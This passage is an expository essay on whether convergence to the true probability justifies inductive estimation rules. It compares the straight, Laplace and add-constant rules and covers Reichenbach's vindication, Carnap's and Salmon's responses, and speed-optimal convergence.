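# Does convergence to the true probability justify a rule for estimating it? Limiting consistency and finite-sample performance

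## Estimating a probability from a frequency, and what convergence means

A probability rule uses a record of past outcomes to estimate the probability of the next one. Many such rules are what statisticians call consistent, meaning that the estimate converges to the true probability as the record grows without limit. Philosophers, most famously Charles Sanders Peirce and Hans Reichenbach, have offered consistency as a reason to trust a rule. Others doubt that it is a strong reason, because very different rules are consistent and every real record is finite.

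Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias ten times and gets 7 heads. The straight rule estimates the probability of heads on the next toss as the observed frequency, 7/10, or 0.700. The Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) rule first adds half a head and half a tail to the counts, which gives 7.5/11, or 0.682. The Laplace rule, also called the rule of succession, adds one head and one tail, which gives 8/12, or 0.667.

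The straight rule seems a natural choice because its estimate, k/n for k successes in n trials, is the probability that makes the observed record most likely. Ronald Fisher (1922) used this criterion in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*. But when every trial succeeds, the straight rule gives certainty. Pierre-Simon Laplace counted 1,826,213 days in 5,000 years of recorded sunrises and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again, which is what the Laplace rule gives. He added that anyone who understood what regulates the days should give far longer odds. The straight rule would have made the next sunrise certain after the first morning. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, argue that a method must be flawed if it reaches certainty from finite experience.

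### The add-constant family

The Laplace and KT rules are two cases of one formula. Let p be the true probability, the fixed chance with which the coin lands heads. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible values of p, chosen before the first toss. For a coin the convenient prior is the Beta distribution, whose density at p is proportional to

p^(a−1) · (1−p)^(b−1),

where a and b are positive constants. If the coin's chance is p, the probability of k heads in n tosses is proportional to p^k · (1−p)^(n−k). Bayes's theorem multiplies the two expressions, and the exponents add:

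p^(k+a−1) · (1−p)^(n−k+b−1).

This is another Beta distribution, with constants k+a and n−k+b. The probability of heads on the next toss is the average value of p under it. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first constant divided by the sum of the two, so the estimate is

(k+a)/(n+a+b).

This is the add-constant rule. The constants a and b act like heads and tails seen before the data, so statisticians call them pseudo-counts. They need not be whole numbers. The estimate is a weighted average of the observed frequency, with weight n, and the prior mean a/(a+b), with weight a+b. The larger a+b is, the less the data move the estimate. After 7 heads in ten tosses, the Laplace rule (a=b=1) gives 0.7 a weight of 10 and 0.5 a weight of 2. With a=b=50, the same tosses move the estimate only from 0.5 to 57/110, or about 0.518. The straight rule is the limiting case in which both pseudo-counts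 shrink to zero. It does not correspond to a proper prior, because the density with a=b=0 has infinite total area.

Setting a=b=1 makes the prior flat, so every value of p is equally likely beforehand. Fisher called this way of expressing ignorance extremely arbitrary and gave an example. Suppose we measure the coin's bias by an angle θ with sin θ = 2p − 1, and spread belief evenly over θ instead of p. In terms of p, the even spread becomes a density proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)), which is the Beta prior with a=b=1/2. Harold Jeffreys later recommended this prior on other grounds, and it yields the KT rule. Spreading belief evenly over p therefore gives 0.667 for the coin, while spreading it evenly over θ gives 0.682. A century after Fisher, Martin and colleagues still count this disagreement between "noninformative" priors against both answers.

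### What it means for an estimate to converge

A rule is consistent if, for every true probability p and every margin e > 0, the chance that the estimate misses p by e or more goes to zero as the sample size n grows. UW-Madison's *Asymptotic Evaluations* (2016) gives this definition, which is the modern one. Fisher, who brought the word into statistics, used a slightly different definition, which required that a statistic calculated from the whole population equal the quantity it estimates. He wrote that this was "often the only test applied".

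The straight rule is consistent for a coin by the law of large numbers, which James Bernoulli proved in work published in 1713, after thinking about the problem for twenty years. LibreTexts' *Discrete Random Variables* recounts that he worried there might be some level of confidence, short of certainty, that no number of trials could exceed. There is no such limit, and Pafnuty Chebyshev's inequality now gives a proof in a few lines.

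Write f for the observed frequency k/n. Score each toss 1 for heads and 0 for tails; a single score has mean p and variance p(1−p). Because the tosses are independent, their variances add, so f has mean p and variance p(1−p)/n. This variance is the average of the squared error (f − p)². Whenever f misses p by e or more, the squared error is at least e², so its average is at least e² times the chance of such a miss. Divide by e² and the result is

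P(|f − p| ≥ e) ≤ p(1−p)/(ne²) ≤ 1/(4ne²).

The last step holds because p(1−p) is at most 1/4, its value at p = 1/2. The right-hand side goes to zero as n grows, which proves the law.

The bound also gives a sufficient number of tosses for a chosen margin of error. Berkeley's CS 70 notes *Concentration Inequalities and the Law of Large Numbers* (2026) show that 500 tosses put the frequency within 0.1 of p with probability at least 95%, and that a margin of 0.01 takes 50,000. These numbers are larger than necessary because Chebyshev's inequality is loose. In a LibreTexts example with p = 0.3 and 100 tosses, the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.21 on the probability of an error of 0.1 or more, while the exact probability is about 0.04.

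For any record, the add-constant estimate (k+a)/(n+a+b) differs from k/n by at most the larger of a and b, divided by n+a+b. This bound goes to zero as n grows, so every add-constant rule is consistent, as k/n is. For the Laplace rule, the bound is 0.083 after ten tosses and about 0.001 after a thousand. With a=b=50, it is still 0.045 after a thousand tosses.

The final bound, 1/(4ne²), does not contain p, so someone who knows nothing about the coin can use it to choose a sample size in advance that works for every coin. This is uniform convergence, which means that for each margin and level of confidence, one sample size works for all possible truths. Pointwise convergence is weaker. It requires only that for each possible truth, some sample size works. That size may depend on the unknown truth, so we may never be able to say that we have enough data. The philosopher Hanti Lin (2024) points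 out in *Convergence to the Truth* that the two definitions differ only in the order of "there exists" and "for every".

Changing only the measure of error can destroy uniformity. Suppose the estimate must be within 10% of p itself, instead of within a fixed margin of 0.1. For the same 95% confidence, Chebyshev's inequality now requires 2,000 tosses if p is 0.5 and about two million if p is 0.001. No number of tosses is enough for every p, because however many someone plans, some coins are so biased towards tails that the record will almost certainly contain no heads. The straight rule's estimate is then zero, a relative error of 100%.

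Niemiro and Zieliński (2012), in *Remarks on Uniform Convergence of Random Variables and Statistics*, discuss a related case that textbooks get wrong. The standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion relies on a normal approximation that does not hold uniformly in p. At any fixed n, the chance that the interval contains p falls to zero as p approaches 0, because the sample then almost always has no successes and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. They also show that convergence in the law of large numbers can be pointwise but not uniform. For exponentially distributed waiting times, the sample average converges to the true mean for every value of that mean, but at every sample size there are means for which the average is almost certainly off by more than a given margin.

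A stronger form of convergence, called almost sure convergence, requires that, with probability one, the running frequency eventually enters any given margin around p and stays there. The law proved above only makes a miss improbable at each large n taken separately. For the coin, the stronger law also holds, uniformly in p.

### Two things an estimate might converge to

The proof assumed a source with a fixed chance and independent trials. Not everything people want to predict comes from such a source, but a rule can instead estimate a limiting frequency, which doesn't require one. If the share of heads in an endless sequence of heads and tails approaches some value as the sequence continues, that value is the limiting frequency, however the sequence arose. A sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails has a limiting frequency of 1/2, even though its next entry isn't a matter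 of chance. Some sequences have no limiting frequency. For example, if runs of heads and tails alternate and each run is twice as long as the one before, the share of heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

Reichenbach's argument for induction concerns limiting frequencies. A limiting frequency is the limit of k/n, so when it exists, the straight rule converges to it by definition, without any theorem or assumption of independence. This convergence can only be pointwise, because no sample size guarantees that the estimate is close to the limit for every sequence. The first million entries of a sequence place no restriction on its limit, so an observer who has seen a million heads in a row may be looking at the start of a sequence whose limiting frequency of heads is zero.

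The law of large numbers connects limiting frequency and chance. *The Law of Large Numbers and Interpreting Probability* describes the frequentist reading of probability, on which an event's probability corresponds to its long-run frequency in repeated trials. If the trials are independent and the event has the same chance p in each, then with probability one the limiting frequency exists and equals p. A fair coin could still land heads forever, though the probability of that is zero. Without those assumptions, a limiting frequency may still exist, but there may be no single chance p for it to equal.

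### Measuring how far off an estimate is

Comparing rules on finite samples requires a measure of error. The simplest is squared error, the square of the distance between the estimate and p. If the coin that gave 7 heads in 10 really has p = 0.6, the straight rule's squared error is 0.0100 and the Laplace rule's is 0.0044. If it has p = 0.8, the straight rule's is still 0.0100 but the Laplace rule's is larger, at 0.0178.

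Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the actual outcome, so it can be calculated without knowing p. If the eleventh toss lands heads, the straight rule's loss is −ln 0.700, or 0.357, and the Laplace rule's is 0.405. If it lands tails, the losses are 1.204 and 1.099. A forecaster who knew p would have the smallest expected log loss. The expected extra loss from using an estimate instead is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2026) explains for prediction problems in general. With p = 0.6, the divergence is 0.023 for the straight rule's estimate of 0.700 and 0.010 for the Laplace rule's 0.667. According to *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008), the KT rule came from Krichevsky's search for the predictor with the smallest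 average KL error over all sources with independent, identical trials.

All these figures depend on having happened to see 7 heads. Risk is a rule's expected loss at a given sample size, averaged over every record the source might produce, so it depends on p and not on the particular record observed. For squared error, it equals the squared bias plus the variance, a decomposition that Brown University's *Consistency* (2023) presents alongside the definition of convergence. For ten tosses, which rule has the lower risk depends on p. At p = 0.9, the straight rule has no bias, so its risk is its variance, 0.0090. The Laplace rule's estimates average 0.833, which gives a squared bias of 0.0044, a variance of 0.0063 and a risk of 0.0107. At p = 0.5, the straight rule's risk is 0.0250 and the Laplace rule's is 0.0174.

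### Three forms of the question

"Does convergence justify a rule?" runs together three questions whose answers need not agree.

Frequentist statisticians mostly treat convergence as necessary for a good rule; Lin describes consistency as their minimum qualification for a justified method. Lecture notes from UW-Madison use it more modestly, to narrow the field to a class of estimators within which one can sensibly look for the best. But a rule that does not converge can still do better on a small sample. A rule that ignores the data and always returns 0.5 converges to the truth only for a fair coin, yet after ten tosses it has a smaller squared-error risk than the straight rule for every p between about 0.35 and 0.65. Someone who will only ever see ten tosses of a nearly fair coin might reasonably question whether convergence matters to them.

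Consistency constrains only the limit of the estimates, not the estimate at any particular sample size. Critics of Peirce and Reichenbach have mostly attacked the idea that convergence alone is enough to justify a rule.

Convergence is not enough to decide between the three rules in the opening example, because all three converge and they still return 0.700, 0.682 and 0.667. Fisher found the same problem with two consistent ways of estimating the spread of a normal distribution. Many people doing calculations in 1922 used the less accurate one because it was consistent, and needed 14% more observations to match the other. Fisher therefore added a criterion for large samples, efficiency, by which the best statistic is the one with the smallest probable error. He considered this criterion incomplete too, because methods may agree in large samples "and yet differ for all finite samples".

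## The argument from convergence and the rules it lets in

Peirce thought that induction corrects itself and therefore needs no guarantee of being right on any one occasion. Someone who draws a handful of beans from a bag, finds that two thirds of them are white and concludes that two thirds of the bag is white may be badly wrong. But if they keep drawing at random and revising the conclusion to match the proportion drawn, the error will eventually shrink. In his 1878 essay *The Doctrine of Chances*, Peirce recognized that death poses a problem for this argument, because it makes the number of anyone's inferences finite. He answered that a logical person must care about the results of an unlimited community of inquirers.

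Peirce's bag of beans example assumes random draws. Reichenbach wanted an argument that assumes nothing about how the world produces its records, because he was trying to answer David Hume. Hume had argued that nobody can show, without circularity, that inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones will succeed. Logic alone cannot show it, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. Experience cannot show it either, because inferring future success from past success is itself such an inference.

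### Reichenbach's vindication

Reichenbach accepted all of this but denied that a justification has to prove that induction will succeed. *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an extract from his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*, gives the example of a physician who does not know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could, and so has reason enough to operate. Elsewhere in the book, he describes a fisherman who does better to take his net even though he does not know whether there are fish in the sea.

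To apply this reasoning, Reichenbach had to say what induction is for. He set its aim as finding series of events whose frequency converges towards a limit. He thought this covered the ordinary aim of foreseeing the future, since he defined a probability as a limiting frequency, and a strict law is then the special case where the limit is 1. The argument can now run for any sequence of outcomes:

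1. Either the sequence has a limiting frequency or it does not.
2. If it has one, the straight rule finds it.
3. If it has none, no rule finds it, because there is nothing to find.
4. So the straight rule finds the limit if any rule does, and nobody loses anything by using it.

The second step holds by definition, since a limiting frequency is the limit of k/n and k/n is the straight rule's estimate.

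Reichenbach called each estimate a posit, a statement we act on as if it were true without knowing that it is, as a gambler does when betting on a horse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* works through a sequence of tosses that begins heads, heads, tails, tails. After three tosses, the straight rule posits that the frequency of heads will stay within 0.05 of 2/3. The fourth toss brings the frequency down to 1/2, so the posit was false and the rule replaces it. If the sequence has a limiting frequency, the rule makes only finitely many false posits at any given margin. This is what Reichenbach meant by calling the method self-corrective.

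The philosopher Herbert Feigl called this kind of argument a vindication. It defends a rule by showing that it serves a goal, whereas a validation derives the rule from a more basic principle. Critics have therefore asked whether Reichenbach chose the right goal, and whether we really lose nothing by using the rule.

Schurz (2021), in *Reichenbach's best alternative account to the problem of induction*, thinks that Reichenbach changed the aim of induction while claiming only to make it precise. Most people who make inductive inferences want to know what will happen next, or how often something will happen in the next hundred cases. Someone who knows that the limiting frequency of heads for a fair coin is exactly 1/2 can still predict single tosses no better than by guessing. A limiting frequency can also mislead people about the next outcome, as when heads and tails strictly alternate.

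If the aim is prediction, the third step is false. In the sequence of alternating runs that double in length, a forecaster who always predicts a repeat of the last toss is wrong only when a new run starts, which happens nine times in the first 1,023 tosses. The frequency of heads has no limit, yet this method predicts almost perfectly. The usual version of this objection has a clairvoyant in place of the forecaster. Briesen, who tries to rescue Reichenbach's argument in *In Defence of Science*, considers it the most devastating of the objections he discusses.

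Reichenbach knew of the problem and replied that a clairvoyant's success would itself be a regularity in the world. We could keep a record of the clairvoyant's predictions, apply the straight rule to it, and find the frequency of correct ones. He was right, and the method works for the forecaster who predicts repeats, whose success rate converges to 1. But as the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out, this gives us a reason to listen to the clairvoyant, not a reason to apply the straight rule to the events themselves, which Reichenbach had set out to defend. Schurz has developed the idea into what he calls meta-induction, a strategy of tracking the success of every available method and using the record to decide what to predict. He aims to prove that this strategy does at least as well as any method it tracks. Even if the proof succeeds, it does not favour the straight rule over the Laplace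 rule as a method to track.

The claim that we lose nothing by using the rule also depends on our aim. Briesen notes that if we want to avoid false beliefs as well as gain true ones, we have a third option, suspending judgment. In a sequence without a limit, the straight rule leads to one false belief after another about the limiting frequency, and suspending judgment avoids them. Briesen replies that we often cannot wait, because we have to eat something and go somewhere. This seems right, but it makes the vindication depend on a practical need to answer.

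Even if we grant the aim and the need to answer, the conclusion is modest. Shaffer (2017), in *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, quotes Laurence BonJour's complaint that Reichenbach gives us no reason to think that any inductive conclusion is likely to be true. Reichenbach would have agreed, since he told Bertrand Russell in a 1949 letter that making a posit requires no belief in its truth. Shaffer defends the argument with decision theory. He argues that if we cannot know whether the world is orderly, we should choose the option whose worst outcome is no worse than that of any other.

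### No sample size is large enough

The vindication guarantees that the estimate will eventually get close to the limit, but it puts no bound on how long this takes. For any number n, a sequence of n zeros followed by ones forever has a limiting frequency of 1. After n outcomes the straight rule's estimate is 0, so its error is as large as possible. If n is a million, the estimate reaches 0.5 only at the two-millionth outcome and 0.99 only at the hundred-millionth.

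The sample sizes that the law of large numbers gives for a coin depend on the tosses being independent and having a fixed chance of heads. Under those assumptions, a coin with a chance of heads near 1 will almost never produce a million tails in a row. Reichenbach could not use these assumptions to justify induction without circularity, because they are claims about unobserved cases as well as observed ones.

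The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach* reports that he admitted in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that, without further assumptions, we can say nothing about the rate of convergence or how confident we may be that a frequency has settled. He hoped that comparing many sequences would help. Suppose scientists measure gravity in ten places and nine of the series give values close to the accepted one. Applying the straight rule to the series themselves, we posit a 9/10 chance that such a result is right. Reichenbach believed that this cross-checking speeds up convergence, but a later critic, Creary, argued that this doesn't follow from Reichenbach's premises. The 9/10 is itself an observed frequency, so it may also be far from its limit.

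Reichenbach also tried replacing the limit with what he called a practical limit. He acknowledged that we are interested only in finite sequences, because no lifetime, and no history of the human race, contains any others. A sequence has a practical limit if its frequency settles within a small margin by some chosen horizon, say 10,000 observations. If it does, the straight rule will find the value by then. This answers the complaint that infinite sequences are irrelevant, but it adds a condition we cannot check in advance, since nobody can tell from the first 500 observations whether the frequency will have settled by the 10,000th. Schurz adds that the practical limit weakens the case for the straight rule in particular. Once time matters, another method may find the value well before the straight rule does, and would then be better. Reichenbach wrote that one cannot maintain that the rule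 of induction is the best method of approximation. He claimed only that we can use it to find better ones.

John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead is the standard short form of the objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark Glymour replies that any method that succeeds in the short run will also succeed in the long run, so long-run success is necessary for short-run success. This holds only if "succeeds in the short run" means getting close to the truth and staying there. A rule that gives the observed frequency for the first thousand trials and then repeats its thousandth answer forever would serve everyone who stops at a thousand as well as the straight rule does, but in general it would not converge. Franz Huber defends convergence more carefully by comparing it to logical consistency, which nobody thinks is sufficient for having true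 beliefs but which we can still reasonably demand as a minimum.

### Rules that share the guarantee

A minimum requirement is useful to the extent that it excludes things. Convergence excludes the rule that always answers 0.5 and the rule that answers 1 − k/n, which converges to 1 − p, but Reichenbach saw that it does not exclude much else. If we add a correction c to the observed frequency, where c may depend on n and on the record, the corrected rule converges to the limiting frequency in every sequence that has one, provided that c shrinks to zero as n grows and the result always stays between 0 and 1. Reichenbach excluded clairvoyance because nobody knows whether a clairvoyant's correction shrinks to zero, but he accepted all the rules for which we can prove that it does.

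The add-constant rules are among them, because of the bound given earlier on how far their estimates can be from k/n. To prove the bound, write f for k/n and subtract it from the estimate:

(k+a)/(n+a+b) − k/n = [a(n−k) − bk] / [n(n+a+b)] = [a(1−f) − bf] / (n+a+b).

The quantity a(1−f) − bf is a weighted average of a and −b, with weights 1−f and f. It therefore lies between −b and a, so its absolute value is at most the larger of the two pseudo-counts. Dividing by n+a+b gives the bound, max(a,b)/(n+a+b). The proof uses only arithmetic on the counts and doesn't assume that the outcomes are independent or random, so the result covers Reichenbach's arbitrary sequences as well as the coin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy tabulates another rival, whose correction works out as (1−2f)/n. After a single toss that lands heads, this rule estimates the frequency of heads as 0. After eight tosses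 with three heads, it gives 13/32, while the straight rule gives 12/32.

These rules are at least recognisable as attempts to learn from data, but the argument from convergence also lets in a rule that gives 0.9 for the first million trials, whatever happens in them, and the observed frequency from then on. The correction in this million-trial rule is 0.9 − f up to the millionth trial and zero afterwards, so the rule converges in every sequence in which the straight rule does. The table compares four rules on a record in which 20% of the outcomes are successes at every stage.

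| Rule | 2 in 10 | 200 in 1,000 | 20,000 in 100,000 | 2 million in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rule | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Laplace rule | 0.250 | 0.201 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Add-constant, a=b=50 | 0.473 | 0.227 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Million-trial rule | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.200 |

The million could be replaced by the number of observations humans will ever make. The rule would still provably converge, but nobody would ever see it give a sensible answer.

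The same trick works for any finite set of answers. Suppose someone wants to say 0.02 after 7 heads in 10 tosses, 0.99 after 8 heads in 10, and something equally strange for each of a thousand other records. The new rule gives these answers for the listed records and the observed frequency for all others. Because the list is finite, the rule matches the straight rule for every record longer than the longest one listed, so it converges. Nobody can therefore criticise an answer, or a lifetime of answers, on the ground that no convergent rule would give it. Genin and Kelly (2015), in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, make the same point about scientific theories in general. They write that solving a problem in the limit puts no constraint on what to say in response to any particular information, because convergence "can always begin later".

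Requiring uniform convergence, instead of the weaker pointwise convergence that Reichenbach had to settle for, would not exclude the million-trial rule either. For coin tosses, some sample size guarantees the straight rule's accuracy for every p. The million-trial rule has the same guarantee at that size, or at a million and one tosses if that size is a million or less.

### Carnap's objection

Rudolf Carnap, who was building a rival theory of induction, made the objection in *On Inductive Logic* (1945). He credited Reichenbach with being the first to see that a justification of induction must refer to its success in some sense, and that success could mean something weaker than guaranteed truth. He also agreed that any procedure that fails to approach the limiting frequency is inferior to Reichenbach's rule. But he pointed out that infinitely many other rules also approach it, including the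 Laplace rule and his own.

Carnap's rule estimates the frequency of a property as (s₁+w)/(s+k). Here s is the number of things observed, and s₁ is the number of them that had the property. The language distinguishes k basic kinds (k has this meaning only in this formula), and the property covers w of them. For a property that covers one kind out of two, this is the Laplace rule. Carnap concluded that his inductive logic was justified to the same extent as Reichenbach's rule, "as far as the only criterion of justification so far developed goes". The rules give different numbers for the same evidence, so he asked for a stronger criterion that could compare any two of them. He suggested measuring a rule by its total balance over a comprehensive system of wagers, but admitted that nobody yet had an exact version of this.

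Suppose a gambler uses the million-trial rule and therefore pays 90 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the next outcome is a success. After 100,000 trials with 20,000 successes, the gambler still pays 90 cents. If the next 100,000 trials go the same way, the tickets cost $90,000 and return $20,000. A gambler who uses the straight rule pays about 20 cents a ticket and breaks even. Both rules converge to the true probability, so convergence gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

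Reichenbach had two answers to the problem of rival rules. He gave one in 1938, before Carnap wrote, when he said that the straight rule has the "smallest risk" among the convergent methods. He did not define risk, and the obvious readings do not support his claim. If risk means expected squared error, the Laplace rule has a smaller risk after ten tosses of a fair coin. If it means the furthest the estimate could be from the limit, whatever the later tosses, then after ten heads in ten tosses the straight rule gives 1 and could be wrong by 1, while the Laplace rule gives 11/12 and could be wrong by at most 11/12. The safest estimate in this sense is always 1/2, which can never be wrong by more than 1/2, but a rule that always gives it does not converge.

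His other answer was that the choice doesn't matter. In 1938 he said it has no great relevance, since all these methods lead to the same limit if we continue them long enough. In 1949 he treated the rival rules as equivalent descriptions and preferred the straight rule because it is simpler to handle. He called this descriptive simplicity, which is a matter of convenience, like the choice between metres and feet, and has no bearing on truth.

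This reply is fair for some pairs of rules. After 100,000 observations, the straight rule and the Laplace rule differ by at most 0.00001, so the choice between them rarely matters. But the reply fails for the whole class of convergent rules, because it includes the million-trial rule and others that are arbitrarily slower. Two convergent rules need to agree only in the limit, whereas metres and feet give the same length at every measurement. Wesley Salmon, who had been Reichenbach's doctoral student, rejected the reply for a similar reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, he argued that descriptive simplicity applies to equivalent statements, and that convergent rules are not equivalent in any empirical sense because they do not converge uniformly.

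Huber has tried to revive the equivalence by pointing out that classical logic also has many systems of rules, and that we don't ask for a justification for using one instead of another. But those systems all license the same inferences, whereas the straight rule and the million-trial rule license different bets for a million trials.

Briesen defends the straight rule differently, arguing that it is more fundamental because its rivals work only by gradually approaching it. Reichenbach made a similar claim when he wrote that all other principles must converge with his. But if the Laplace rule approaches the straight rule, then the straight rule also approaches the Laplace rule. The definition of a limiting frequency doesn't favour the straight rule either. We define it as the limit of k/n, but (k+1)/(n+2) has the same limit in every sequence, so we could have used that instead. The straight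 rule is simpler, but we can't infer from convergence that a simpler rule is likelier to be close to the truth after ten observations.

### Salmon's attempt to single out the straight rule

Salmon accepted that Reichenbach's argument allowed too many rules, and proposed two kinds of further condition meant to eliminate all but one.

The first are what he called normalizing conditions. A rule's estimates must not be negative, and the estimates for a complete set of mutually exclusive categories must add up to one. These conditions are modest, but they exclude many rules. Any rule that adds the same nonzero correction c to the frequency of every category fails, because the frequencies add up to one and so, with m categories, the estimates add up to 1 + mc. The million-trial rule fails in the same way if we apply it to every category, because it gives both heads and tails 0.9. It passes if we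 state it as a rule about heads and give tails whatever is left. All the add-constant rules pass too. After 7 heads in ten tosses, for example, the Laplace rule gives 8/12 to heads and 4/12 to tails.

To deal with these rules, Salmon added linguistic invariance. What we infer from a body of evidence should depend on the content of the evidence, and the words we use to describe it should make no difference. Suppose someone draws ten balls from an urn and none is red. If we sort the balls into red and not red, the Laplace rule adds one pseudo-count to each of two categories and estimates the frequency of red as

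(0+1)/(10+2) = 1/12.

If instead we sort them into red, blue and green, the rule adds one to each of three categories and gives

(0+1)/(10+3) = 1/13.

The estimate for red has changed from 0.083 to 0.077, although nobody has drawn another ball. With a hundred colour words it would be 1/110. Carnap's rule behaves in the same way, and Carnap himself had noted that the Laplace rule needs some restriction to avoid contradictions. Requiring convergence doesn't rule out this dependence on the number of colour words, because 1/(n+2) and 1/(n+3) both go to zero as n grows. The straight rule gives 0/10 under every classification.

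Salmon argued in *On Vindicating Induction* (1963) that the two conditions together lead every alternative to Reichenbach's rule into contradiction. There is a short derivation that shows how this is supposed to work. Suppose that the estimate for a category depends only on the number of draws, n, and on how many of them fell in that category. Write g(k) for the estimate when the count is k. Take three categories with counts i, j and the rest. The estimates add up to one:

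g(i) + g(j) + g(n−i−j) = 1.

Now merge the first two categories under one word. The draws haven't changed, and the estimates must again add up to one:

g(i+j) + g(n−i−j) = 1.

Subtracting one line from the other gives g(i+j) = g(i) + g(j), so g(k) = k × g(1). If one category contains all n draws, every other category has a count of zero and an estimate of g(0) = 0, so the full category's estimate, g(n), must be one. Therefore g(1) = 1/n and g(k) = k/n, which is the straight rule.

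This derivation of the straight rule doesn't use convergence. Its support for the rule depends on whether its assumptions are acceptable, and convergence doesn't make them more acceptable.

Ian Hacking soon raised difficulties in *Salmon's Vindication* (1965). In 1968 he showed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that three conditions are necessary and sufficient to select the straight rule from the convergent rules. Two are stronger versions of Salmon's conditions. The third, symmetry, requires that the estimate not depend on the order of the outcomes. The derivation above used symmetry in the assumption that only the counts matter.

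Dropping the symmetry requirement allows strange rules again. For the first million draws, one such rule assigns a frequency of 1 to the category of the latest draw and 0 to every other category. After that, it follows the observed frequency. Its estimates are never negative and always add up to one, its estimate for red is the same whether we have one word or five for the other colours, and it converges. Yet after 999,999 red balls and one blue one, it gives blue a frequency of 1 and red a frequency of 0. Some rules without symmetry are sensible. For example, a rule that estimates the frequency from only the more recent half of the record might suit a source that drifts, and it also converges whenever there is a limit.

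Statisticians who treat probability as a degree of belief routinely require symmetry, which they call exchangeability, and present it as a judgment about the case at hand. Salmon could not do this, because he and Reichenbach took probability to be a frequency in the world. On their view, the claim that order makes no difference is a factual one about the population. Evidence for it would have to come from earlier inductions, but Reichenbach's rule was supposed to work for someone who had made none.

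The straight rule itself violates linguistic invariance unless we restrict the vocabulary. Nelson Goodman showed this with the invented word "grue", which applies to things observed before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the straight rule posits a limiting frequency of 1 for each. The two posits cannot both be right, since an emerald first observed after the date is grue only if it is blue. Hitchcock (2017), in the *Introductory Essay* to the anniversary edition of Salmon's *The Foundations of Scientific Inference*, notes that Salmon thought his own vindication needed an answer to Goodman. Salmon's answer was to restrict the predicates that the rule may use.

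That restriction weakens the case against the rival rules. If we may treat only some words as fit for induction, a defender of the Laplace rule may do the same and choose one privileged set of categories to count. Carnap accepted something like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that in his system, how far evidence confirms a hypothesis is relative to a language. A defender can also avoid the contradiction without privileging any set of categories, by attaching the pseudo-counts to the properties themselves. For example, red could get one pseudo-count, and blue and green half each. If we merge blue and green into "not red", their pseudo-counts add up to one, so the estimate for red is 1/12 under either description. Someone has to choose the weights, and people may choose differently, but their disagreement doesn't make the rule contradict itself.

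Salmon eventually conceded much of this. In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* (1991), he acknowledged that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most other philosophers, and that the conditions he himself had added "did not do the whole job". He proposed treating symmetry as a wager that we adopt provisionally while exploring a sequence and then test against the data. But suppose a thousand draws show no sign that order matters. To conclude that it won't matter in the next thousand, we have to project an observed pattern onto unobserved cases. That requires a rule of induction, which the wager was supposed to help us choose.

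## Requiring faster or steadier convergence

Salmon's extra conditions concerned vocabulary and the order of observations, not how well a rule finds the limit. Someone who agrees with Reichenbach that success is what justifies a rule can instead demand a stricter kind of success. Two rules that both reach the limit may differ in how soon they get there or how often they give up a correct answer on the way. If a stricter kind of convergence rules out some of the early answers that convergence alone allows, Carnap's 1945 objection is weaker than it looked.

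### Juhl's speed-optimal rules

In 1994 the philosopher Cory Juhl asked what would follow if a rule had to reach the limiting frequency as quickly as possible. Different rules are quick on different sequences, so rules are compared on one sequence and margin at a time. Rule A beats rule B on a sequence with limiting frequency L and a margin e if, for some m, A's estimates stay within e of L from the mth outcome onward, while B's estimate after m outcomes misses L by more than e. Rule A is faster than rule B if A beats B on at least one sequence and margin, and B never beats A on any. A convergent rule is speed-optimal if no convergent rule is faster.

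On a sequence of all heads, the straight rule settles within 0.15 of the limiting frequency sooner than the Laplace rule. Its estimate is 1 from the first toss, while the Laplace rule's estimate first comes within 0.15 of 1 at the fifth, when it is 6/7. On a sequence that strictly alternates heads and tails, the Laplace rule settles within that margin sooner. Its estimates are within 0.15 of 1/2 from the second toss onwards, whereas the straight rule still gives 2/3 after the third. So neither rule is faster on every sequence.

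A rule that converges faster than a rival on even one sequence does not count as slower than that rival overall. The add-constant rule with a=b=50 takes 234 heads in a row to come within 0.15 of 1, whereas the straight rule estimates 1 after the first head. But on the alternating sequence, the add-constant rule stays within 0.01 of 1/2 from the first toss, while the straight rule does so only from the fiftieth.

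Juhl proved that the straight rule is speed-optimal and that uncountably many convergent rules are not. A convergent rule is speed-optimal if it is monotonic, meaning that another head never lowers the estimate and another tail never raises it, but some speed-optimal rules are not monotonic. Juhl left open the question that mattered most for Reichenbach, which is whether speed-optimality places any restriction on the estimates a rule may give on small records.

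### What speed requires of early estimates

Nielsen and Wofsey, in *Speed-Optimal Induction and Dynamic Coherence*, showed that requiring speed-optimal convergence restricts a rule's short-run estimates. Their example is a rule that copies the straight rule except when the record is tails, tails, where it gives 0.5 instead of 0. After a single tail, this rule gives 0, even though its next estimate will be 0.5 whether the next toss is heads or tails, because the straight rule also gives 0.5 after a tail and a head.

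Replacing the estimate of 0 with 0.5 therefore makes the rule faster. On the sequence that repeats tails, heads forever, with a margin of 0.2, the altered rule stays within the margin from the first toss and the original only from the second. The original is not faster on any sequence. The two rules differ only after one tail, so the original could be faster only if it were within the margin at that point and stayed there. But then both 0 and 0.5 lie within the margin, so the altered rule is within it at that point too.

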